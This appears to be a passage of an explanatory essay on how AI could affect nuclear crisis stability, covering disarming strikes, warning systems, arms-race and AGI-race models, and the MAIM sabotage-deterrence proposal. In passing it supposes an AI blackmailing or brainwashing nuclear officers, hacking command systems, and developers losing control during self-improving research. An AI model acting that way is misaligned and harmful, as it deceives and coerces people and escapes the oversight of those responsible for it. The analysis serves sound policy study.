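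Good tracking helps the attacker a lot, reducing the total number of surviving nuclear weapons from about 100 to about 36, but 36 could still destroy many of the attacker's cities. If the attacker also had a defence that stopped 80 percent of them, about 7 would get through. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100 mobile launchers, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one.

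These calculations treat every success and failure as independent, but in a real attack they would not be. A fault in the tracking software could make the attacker miss dozens of launchers at once, but a cyberattack on the command system might stop all the surviving launchers from receiving an order to fire. AI would be most dangerous if it made such a cyberattack possible, because the attacker would no longer have to destroy the launchers one at a time.

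### Finding missiles and submarines

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out the arguments on both sides. Those who worry about AI argue that drones could watch mobile launchers continuously, while algorithms combined data from many sensors fast enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines on their way to patrol, and algorithms could predict where to search. The US Office of Naval Research has already run a project, Task Force Ocean, to collect ocean data and train algorithms to track better than people can.

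But even after finding the launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country, send their positions to its own forces and strike before the launchers moved. Underwater drones for tracking submarines have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods with little space for batteries, and communicating underwater is difficult. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors. Horowitz adds that the danger would grow if AI and these related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

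Fearon is more confident that large nuclear forces will remain safe. An attack on submarines, mobile missiles and bombers would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and no country could test the whole operation in advance. He doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could also use decoys, or move submarines to lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy vessels could not follow.

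Fearon draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who goes further and argues that no computer could solve the problem of combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. That claim may be too strong, since an attacker would not need a perfect solution to every version of the problem. But it would need a very good one, because even a small share of missed launchers could destroy the attacker's cities.

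### Attacking command systems and stopping missiles

A state that could not find its rival's weapons might try to prevent their use. An advanced AI might break into a nuclear command system and disable it or take control of it. Fearon thinks countries could guard against this by isolating these systems from outside networks and using encryption backed by random codes on paper. Disabling a command system would also protect the attacker only until the defender restored control. Before then, the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

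People could be a weaker point than computers. Fearon considers an AI that can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the officers who run its command system, and he admits he does not know what could be done. He thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. This may be true of mind control, but ordinary blackmail and deception already exist, and an AI only somewhat better at them could weaken a command system without transforming the rest of society. His argument gives much less reason to rule out this possibility.

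Near-perfect missile defence is the other way to escape retaliation, and Fearon considers it even harder than a disarming strike. An opponent could try to get past the defence with decoys, hypersonic missiles, or weapons that travel part of the way in orbit and change course unpredictably. It could also avoid using missiles by smuggling small bombs into the defender's country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

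These options make it very unlikely that any defence could protect a country completely. But Kent and Thaler's work suggests that a defence does not have to be perfect to weaken stability. If AI improved both tracking and missile defence, a leader might think a first strike would reduce the damage from a war enough to be worthwhile, especially if war already seemed unavoidable.

### Whether countermeasures would keep a crisis stable

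Fearon argues convincingly that a determined nuclear power could keep some ability to retaliate, but crisis stability requires more than that. Kent and colleagues describe first-strike stability as a more demanding standard than deterrence, because each side may prefer peace to war and still prefer striking first to being struck.

Some of the countermeasures would also create dangers of their own. A government that discovered a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its cities might respond in a way that started a crisis. A missile that needs no communication after launch is safe from electronic interference, but nobody can call it back. Fearon recognises that efforts to restore second-strike forces could bring new risks as well as costs. He also accepts that AGI might make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that had not adapted. He doubts that a leader would calmly plan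 such an attack, and thinks the greater danger would come from the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, during an intense crisis or the early stages of a war.

Stability depends heavily on whether a threatened country has time to respond. Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon designed by an AI would still require factories, training and thousands of decisions before an army could use it. These delays would give rivals time to adapt, but they would be much shorter for software that analysed data from existing satellites or found flaws in a command network. New submarines take years to build, but decoys, wider dispersal of mobile launchers and stricter isolation of computers would be faster. A country that had prepared these faster measures in advance would be much safer than one that waited for proof of a threat.

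Similar problems affect conventional forces. Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the Western Pacific, and Fearon thinks better targeting from AGI could help China disable those forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could reduce the danger by relying more on submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. If both sides could penetrate each other's military networks, each might be less confident that its own attack would work, which would encourage caution. But if only one side could do this and could also protect its own networks, it might gain a large advantage, at least for a time.

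### The danger of a mistaken fear

A country can believe it is vulnerable even when it is not. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns that a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel an overwhelming need to strike first.

Relations between the United States and Russia already show some of this danger. According to the publisher's synopsis of a RAND report, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, Russia fears that the United States could use its precise, fast-acting weapons in a disarming strike, and such fears have been a significant source of instability in recent years. They do not depend on whether the United States plans such a strike.

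The force in the table illustrates how a mistake might lead to war. Suppose country A can find only 20 percent of country B's mobile launchers, but B believes that A can find 90 percent. B thinks A would lose much less by striking first, so it considers an attack more likely. But striking first would still be disastrous for B if A's forces were secure. If B would lose 90 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure of an attack before striking was its better choice.

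But B could take steps short of war that made the crisis more dangerous. It could move its mobile launchers out of their bases, prepare to fire as soon as it detected incoming missiles, or allow local commanders to launch without approval from the capital. Each step would make B's forces harder to disarm but would also raise the risk of an accident. A might see the preparations and conclude that B was about to attack. If A also overestimated its ability to track B's launchers, it would underestimate the retaliation it would face after a first strike.

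A could not easily correct B's mistake. If A revealed how well its tracking worked, B might learn how to hide from it and would still have to worry that A had a better system it had not revealed.

### Less time to decide

AI could also affect a crisis by changing how countries detect attacks and decide how to respond. Horowitz notes that if automation speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing too quickly to think through a decision about nuclear weapons. They might then choose riskier policies in advance, such as launching on warning or giving local commanders authority to fire. People under time pressure also rely more on intuition than on careful reasoning.

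Early-warning systems have made serious errors. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. That system did not use machine learning. One that did might recognise launches faster, but its developers would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks, because almost no real examples exist. An enemy might also hack or deceive it.

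Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour of a crisis is 1 in 10,000, and a warning algorithm detects 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 hours without an attack. Only about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. If the crisis worsens and the hourly chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000, about half would be correct. By the thresholds in Schelling's model, a state facing losses of 40 and 100 would then fire on an alarm, while a state facing losses of 90 and 100 would wait for better evidence.

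This calculation assumes that officers interpret the alarm correctly. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, could lead them to treat a 9 percent chance as near certainty. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people performed a monitoring task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to point out, and followed its mistaken advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

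Perimeter, a Soviet automated command system often called the "dead hand", would reportedly have detected a nuclear attack and tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Such a system could make leaders less hasty, since they would know that their country could retaliate even if they died. But if it misidentified an accident or a communications failure as an attack, it could start a nuclear war.

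There are also good reasons to expect caution, since armed forces want weapons that work and leaders do not want to lose control over nuclear war. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Faster detection could even make a crisis safer if leaders used the few extra minutes to check a warning, rather than setting their forces to react sooner.

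### How beliefs about AI affect the risks states take

Horowitz tries to reconcile these arguments by looking at how trust in a technology changes over time. He describes three stages:

- In the automation bias period, people believe a new technology works better than it does. They may give an algorithm too much responsibility for early warning, or take risks in a crisis because they overestimate what their surveillance can see.
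- In the trust gap period, the technology has improved but people trust it too little, often because of earlier failures. They may reject a tool that could have helped them recognise a false alarm.
- In the calibrated period, experience has brought beliefs closer to reality, and people can use the technology where it works and avoid it where it does not.

The first stage, misplaced trust, is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Horowitz's example is the American Patriot missile system, which hit friendly forces in 2003 after its operators relied on faulty identification of friendly and enemy aircraft. His example of the second stage is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better ones were available. Not every technology passes through these stages. A little distrust can also be useful when an algorithm is watching for a nuclear attack.

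Rapid progress in AI could make the third stage harder to reach. Officers might learn the limits of one system and then have to work with a very different one. Horowitz suggests that faster progress might also make algorithms safer before armed forces deploy them, but that would depend on whether reliability improved as quickly as other capabilities. His framework covers AI that performs specific tasks, not AGI, and he acknowledges that there is little evidence yet about how countries will use AI in their nuclear forces.

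His most useful prediction is that countries confident in their second-strike capability will be less willing to take dangerous risks with AI. The United States can keep people in charge of early warning because it expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack. North Korea or Pakistan may find automation more tempting if they fear losing their weapons or leaders before they can respond. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon fits this pattern, because Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than those of the United States. Authoritarian leaders may also want to automate because they may not trust their own soldiers to carry out a launch order.

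If this is right, better American tracking of enemy missiles could lead a rival to hand more nuclear decisions to machines, and so make an accidental launch more likely. Horowitz recommends agreements to keep people in control of nuclear launches and to share information about accidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. But the countries that most fear a disarming strike are the least likely to give up automatic retaliation. They might sign only an agreement that made their forces more secure.

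## Models of the race to build advanced AI first

Race models explain how fast rivals choose to build. The bargaining model instead takes a coming shift in power as given, and the first-strike index compares arsenals that already exist. Several race models now cover AI, but most of them leave out the decision to attack.

### Richardson's arms race

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with two equations, which Nikolaidou and Smith call the standard framework for empirical work on the subject. If *X* and *Y* are the arms of two countries, then:

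change in *X* per year = *kY* − *aX* + *g*

change in *Y* per year = *lX* − *bY* + *h*

Each country adds arms in response to its rival's (*k* and *l*) and cuts back because of the burden of its own, which Richardson called fatigue (*a* and *b*). It would also add arms out of grievance (*g* and *h*), even if its rival had none.

Suppose each country adds arms each year equal to 0.4 of the other's stock in reaction, cuts 0.5 of its own stock out of fatigue, and adds another 10 out of grievance. Both then settle at 100. If the reaction rate rises to 0.45, they settle at 200. If it rises to 0.6, they never settle. In general, the race runs away when the product of the two reaction rates, *k* × *l*, is greater than the product of the two fatigue rates, *a* × *b*. Grievance affects the level at which a stable race settles but not whether the race is stable, so two countries that mildly dislike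 each other can still have a runaway race if both react strongly.

Fatigue, the part of the model that slows a build-up as it grows, fits AI least well. Data centres can earn money, unlike missiles, so an AI build-up may not slow down in this way. *Arms Races* (Intriligator and Brito, 2000) argued that future models would have to include increasing returns to scale in weapons production. AI that helps to build better AI could be an extreme case of such returns.

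The countries in Richardson's model also react only to the arms that exist now. According to *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974), an arms race between such countries has a stable equilibrium, but may not have one if the countries use current trends to predict each other's future arms. Governments that worry about superintelligence are reacting mostly to a prediction.

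Neither country in this model decides whether to fight, so a runaway race does not represent a war. Brito and Intriligator concluded that models in Richardson's tradition cannot show how technology, strategy and crisis stability affect each other.

### Build-ups that lead into or out of danger

Brito and Intriligator modelled a missile war in which each country decides how fast to fire and whether to aim at missiles or cities. A country that attacks both kinds of target starts with missiles and later switches to cities, because a silo is more likely to be empty the longer the war lasts.

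Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, used a model of this kind to connect arms races with the outbreak of war. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, explain the result as a graph, with one country's ability to inflict damage on each axis. If neither country can inflict much damage, either may attack, and each has reason to go first. If only one can inflict a lot, peace depends on that country's restraint, and if both can, each deters the other.

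In a simplified example, a government would accept retaliation by up to 50 missiles to win a war, but never by 200 or more. An attacker fires everything it has at the other side's missiles.

| Missiles (A, B) | Enemy missiles destroyed by each missile | B's survivors if A attacks | A's survivors if B attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | Either may attack |
| 250, 250 | 0.5 | 125 | 125 | Uncertain |
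| 500, 250 | 0.5 | 0 | 375 | Only A may attack |
| 500, 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 250 | Each deters the other |
| 500, 500 | 0.9 | 50 | 50 | Either may attack |
| 3,000, 3,000 | 0.9 | 300 | 300 | Each deters the other |

A build-up from 50 missiles each to 500 each makes both countries safer, and disarming back to 50 would put them in danger again. But if the missiles become more accurate, 500 each no longer deter an attack. Intriligator and Brito similarly found that a race to improve weapons can make a crisis less stable. They also found that the superpowers' race in numbers in the 1960s and 1970s reduced the chance of war and protected both sides against such improvements. However, if each missile could destroy more than one of the enemy's, as missiles with several warheads might, no equal number would be enough to deter an attack.

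This classical model comes closest to addressing how changing capabilities might lead to war, because it follows two countries through an arms build-up and calculates at each point whether either could attack. AI would matter here mostly by improving weapons rather than increasing their number. For example, better tracking of mobile launchers would have the same effect as the change from 0.5 to 0.9.

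However, the map compares only current arsenals, so it leaves out a motive for preventive war. If A has 500 missiles and B has 250 but is building 250 more, A has a reason to attack before it loses the chance. The map also gives little guidance about speed. Two countries that build up together spend less time in danger if they do it quickly, but in the bargaining model a fast shift in favour of one of them causes war. An AI race could involve both kinds of change.

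Kugler and Zagare object that real countries passed through the model's dangerous regions without fighting. Intriligator and Brito date stable mutual deterrence between the superpowers to only around 1974. The United States may have held back before then because it was satisfied with the existing order, but Kugler and Zagare doubt that satisfaction explains why the Soviet Union did not attack China while China's arsenal was still small. They think the model leaves luck as the best explanation. They prefer a theory in which rough equality can bring either war or peace, depending partly on how satisfied the rising country is. They note that only half of past power transitions among major powers led to a major war.

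Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, argued that the results depend on questionable assumptions about what deters an attack and how a nuclear war would unfold. Intriligator and Brito (1986) accepted in their reply, *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, that different assumptions can change a model's results dramatically. For example, the table's result for two countries with 50 missiles each is "Either may attack". If the government would accept retaliation by at most 20 missiles instead of 50, the result would change to "Uncertain", because 25 missiles would survive an attack.

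In a more recent model, from *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), two states choose both how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because deterring an attack takes little military spending. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they have to spend heavily to keep the peace. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. The last finding probably would not apply to a war over superintelligence if the loser also lost its independence.

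### The first AI race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the model that later work on AI races builds on. In the model, teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster is.

For example, suppose that each team has a safety level from 0 to 1, and that its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. The leading team is 0.3 ahead in capability, and both teams know it.

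Hostility between the teams makes the race more dangerous, even though neither wants a disaster. If the teams are complete enemies, each values a rival's safe win at 0, the same as a disaster. The team that is behind will then cut its own safety to overtake whenever the leader's safety level is above 0.3, so the leader goes no higher, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

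Knowing more about a rival can also increase the danger, because a leader that learns its lead is small has a reason to take less care. Abraham and colleagues credit the model with showing which measures reduce the risk of disaster, but object that it does not explain why countries invest in the race.

### The RAND model

In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 model for RAND, each of two countries either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risks. They choose at the same time, with the same information and the same beliefs about the stakes, and exactly one of them develops AGI.

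The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, where *c* covers the harm from loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers.

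With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, a country's expected payoffs are:

| | Other keeps to baseline | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating gains 16 and costs *c*. So accelerating is the better choice whatever the other does when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

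which in this example means when *c* is below 16. At *c* = 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *c* = 30, accelerating alone would bring only 46, so both can keep to the baseline as long as each trusts the other to do so. If acceleration bought less of an advantage, with *x* = 0.4, or if the runner-up received 60 instead of 20, the switch would come at 8 instead of 16.

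Once the other country accelerates, *c* no longer affects the choice, because a country loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too. It still gains 16 by accelerating, so mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however bad the shared catastrophe would be.

But a larger *c* does make trust easier. If *q* is the chance that the other country will accelerate, accelerating is the better choice when *c*(1 − *q*) is less than 16. A country therefore accelerates if it thinks that chance is above 47 percent when *c* = 30, or above 90 percent when *c* = 160.

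Abraham and colleagues then let the race last for many rounds. In each round there is a chance *p* that nobody develops AGI, and the countries instead earn a return from lesser advances in AI. If each country fixes its pace for the whole race, both can keep to the baseline when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *d*,

where *d* is how much more a country earns per round when both keep to the baseline than when it accelerates alone. At *c* = 10, the figure in square brackets is 6. If *p* is 0.9, *d* has to be above 0.67. If *p* is 0.5, it has to be above 6. But a country that accelerated alone might well have better products to sell and earn more in the meantime, which would make *d* negative.

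Countries may still cooperate if they can punish each other. Suppose both agree to keep to the baseline, and both accelerate from then on if either breaks the agreement. A country earns 3 in a round when both keep to the baseline, 4 when it accelerates alone and 2 when both accelerate. With *c* = 10 and *p* = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and breaking it is worth 71.4. With *p* = 0.2, breaking it is worth more than keeping it (63.7 compared with 60.75), because AGI will probably arrive before the punishment.

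The model holds *p* constant, but Abraham and colleagues suggest letting it change as the technology advances. An agreement that worked while AGI was distant could then collapse as AGI came near, when a collapse would be most dangerous. Punishment also requires that each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the last stage of the race, when each country can deploy AGI or wait. Tan calls this a preemption game in the economist's sense of acting before a competitor, and no country attacks another in the model.

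AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. It is worth *V* if it is safe, and otherwise both countries suffer a loss of *D*. Deploying it costs *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the value.

- The leader's payoff is (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.
- The follower's payoff is *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect whether leading is better than following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.8, *D* is 100 and the follower gains nothing. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is above 12.5, but deploying has a positive payoff only when *V* is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where a country deploys even though it expects a net loss. At *V* = 30, leading is worth −6 and following is worth −20.

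If *D* rises to 1,000, the bottom of the region stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region in which rivals deploy at an expected loss. Tan also expects that a limited AI disaster would do little by itself to slow the race, because it would raise each country's estimate of *D* without changing the contest for the prize.

A country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it estimates its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, then with *D* = 100 deploying first is worth an extra 10. That covers the cost of deploying, so the country will race however small the prize. In this case a larger *D* speeds up the race, and the people who most fear a catastrophe may be the most eager to build AGI first.

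Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a nuclear attack survives if its rival also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. Tan argues that a country that waits in the AGI race is ruined if its rival's system fails and dominated if the system works.

The second half of that claim depends on the follower losing nearly everything. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons gives a reason to doubt that it would, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities should be able to keep some of what it values. In the example with *D* = 100, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets 40 percent of the value. For this reason, Tan proposes agreements to share the winner's gains. Tan also proposes a large deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would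 ideally be 2*D*, but Tan concedes that nobody could pay this if *D* were the cost of global ruin.

Tan also assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy. If both countries waited, each would get 0, which is better than −6. Inside the suicide region, the choice therefore looks like the assurance game in the first section, except that Tan's assumptions rule out the peaceful equilibrium.

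Including that equilibrium again changes the effect of a larger catastrophe. Suppose a country that decides to deploy always does so first, and *V* is 30. With *D* = 100, it deploys if it thinks its rival is more than 30 percent likely to deploy. With *D* = 1,000, that threshold rises to 93 percent. Greater danger widens the range in which fear of a rival can cause a disastrous deployment, but a country must also be more afraid of its rival before it deploys.

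### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. They assume that the winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if it paused.

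The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much winning is worth compared with losing, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad losing control would be. Armstrong and colleagues treat a disaster as no worse than losing to a complete enemy. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be much worse, and express its harm as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

When the states are equally capable, the equations give these thresholds for that cost:

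| | Both can agree to pause above | Each pauses even if the other races above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first case, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, both pause even without that trust.

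Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their equations, however, one state always succeeds. Greater uncertainty therefore means that the outcome depends more on luck, so racing improves a state's chances less.

When one state has a large lead, it may also pause while its rival rushes to overtake it, a situation Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states paused or both raced. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once the cost is above about 1.4, but the rival won't pause until the cost is above 3.6, so subversion occurs between those figures.

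They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This is weak evidence for a pause, because none of it shows how leaders weigh a catastrophe against the benefit of winning, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Why the models disagree

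All three recent models include a catastrophe that harms both countries, but they differ on whether one country's restraint reduces the danger while the other is racing. Restraint does not reduce it in the RAND model, because both countries incur *c* in full if either accelerates, even if the careful country gets AGI first. It also does not in Tan's model, because a follower is exposed to whatever risk the leader takes.

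In the moratorium model, a state that pauses might still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. When the states are equally capable and uncertainty is low, the pausing state has an 18 percent chance of beating a rival that races, so pausing reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent. This small reduction is worth the loss of speed if the catastrophe is bad enough.

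Which assumption is better depends on whether only the winner of the race can cause a catastrophe. If the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone, a careful winner protects everyone, so restraint has value even when other competitors show none. Restraint is worth less if a reckless loser can keep developing AI and cause a catastrophe later. Roussel and colleagues recognise this possibility but leave it for future work.

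A small change, making the danger greater when both countries accelerate than when only one does, would also bring the RAND model closer to the moratorium model. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility. If the second country's acceleration added more than 16 to the cost in the example above, that country would do better to keep to the baseline even while its rival accelerated, and mutual acceleration would no longer be an equilibrium.

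Another difference is that Tan's model starts after trust has failed, whereas the other models allow both countries to hold back together. Tan's conclusion is therefore best read as a warning about how a race could end, and it doesn't show that the race was unavoidable.

### What happens when nobody can attack

| Model | What each side chooses | Can it attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson | Nothing, since its reactions are fixed | No |
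| Intriligator and Brito | Whether to start a missile war and how to fight it | Yes |
| Bressler and colleagues | How heavily to arm and whether to attack | Yes |
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much care to take | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated pace | No |
| Tan | Deploy or wait | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | No |

None of these four models of the AI race includes the option to attack another country, though Root's games include sabotage. They describe how fast countries develop AI and the risk of a catastrophe that would affect all of them. The RAND model treats great-power conflict as part of a fixed cost, *c*.

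First, the risk of war in the RAND model does not depend on the winner's gain, *A*. If *A* rises from 100 to 1,000, both countries have a much stronger reason to accelerate, but *c* stays the same. In the bargaining model, a larger shift in power gives the losing side a stronger reason to attack, so the risk of war should rise too. Abraham and colleagues do list a link between rewards and costs as a possible extension.

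Second, countries in the RAND model lose nothing to war if both keep to the baseline, but one of them still gets AGI first and the other ends up with a payoff of 20 instead of 100. A slower, safer race may give the countries more time to adjust, but it does not remove the motive for a preventive attack.

Tan's model has a similar gap near the end of the race. Tan warns that a country might deploy an unsafe system in desperation if it learned that its rival was about to succeed. A real government in that position could also try to destroy the rival's data centres, and might prefer that option if its own system was not ready.

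Even the moratorium model's most peaceful outcome may be unstable in a crisis. In the example with a large lead, both states pause once the cost of losing control is above 3.6. The state that is behind then has a 12 percent chance of winning and gets nothing if it loses, so it could have a strong reason to attack even though it has no reason to race.

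## The view that threats of sabotage can deter a bid for AI dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the option of attacking a rival's AI programme, which most race models leave out, could keep the peace. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and think a state that foresees this may not make the bid. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

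If this view is right, the motive for preventive attack could make AI competition more stable. Its critics mostly accept that the motive exists but doubt that anyone could turn it into a reliable deterrent.

### Why rivals would sabotage a project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. If the rival controls the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses control, the system may threaten everyone. The rival's good intentions would not reduce the danger from a loss of control, and because of the commitment problem, they offer little reassurance about domination. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even a country's allies would have reason to worry about a loss of control.

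*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion and turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. A developer would also be most likely to lose control during a recursion, because the systems would design their own successors with very little oversight.

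Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are also easy to disrupt. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. In 2025 most AI companies lacked the security to keep out a well-resourced state, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer could reduce these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down and let competitors catch up.

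The paper arranges responses on an escalation ladder. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting low on the ladder gives the other side a chance to stop. These attacks are preventive, although supporters of MAIM often call them pre-emptive.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this balance needs maintenance. They propose that rival governments:

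- tell each other which AI projects they would not tolerate, and revise the list as the technology changes;
- make clear how they would escalate;
- build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people;
- avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a threat;
- accept inspections and other checks that help to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

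### Prediction and recommendation

The paper claims that MAIM already describes the world, because states can and would sabotage a threatening project. It also claims that governments should preserve this condition and make it more stable. In his essay for IAPS, Delaney calls these claims descriptive and normative MAIM. Someone could accept the first and reject the second if they thought sabotage very likely but saw it as a danger to prevent.

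Delaney shows that a government's policy would depend on whether it preferred MAIM or an American race for superintelligence. If it preferred MAIM, it might deliberately stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what its projects were doing and disrupt them without using missiles. If it preferred the race, it would protect its data centres, spread training over many sites and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney thinks research on verification and AI safety would be worthwhile in either case.

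He also compares three possible outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. How someone ranks the policies depends on how bad they think nuclear war would be, whether they expect a slowdown to give researchers enough time to make superintelligence safe, and how much they mind China sharing in the future. MAIM may therefore appeal to someone who fears loss of control but seem reckless to someone who mainly fears war.

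Little direct evidence supports the descriptive claim. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks why states had not already threatened or sabotaged each other's AI progress, apart from imposing export controls. A defender of MAIM could reply that no project had yet come close enough to an intelligence recursion. That would explain the lack of attacks, but it would also mean the deterrent was untested.

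### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. MAIM differs from MAD in most of the ways that matter for crisis stability.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | Cities and much of the society around them | An AI project, and possibly other targets later |
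| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards superintelligence |
| Whether the other side can see the trigger | Usually, within minutes | Perhaps only through spying or inspections |
| Whether the target can rebuild | Not for many years | Yes, unless the attacks continue |
| When the response comes | After the feared event | Before the feared event |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made mutual assured destruction (MAD) effective. They think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, a visible threat, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: an ability to respond that would survive an attack, a response that would work, and states' ability to keep control of the technology.

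Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. MAIM also does not depend on identifying the attacker, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never find out who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

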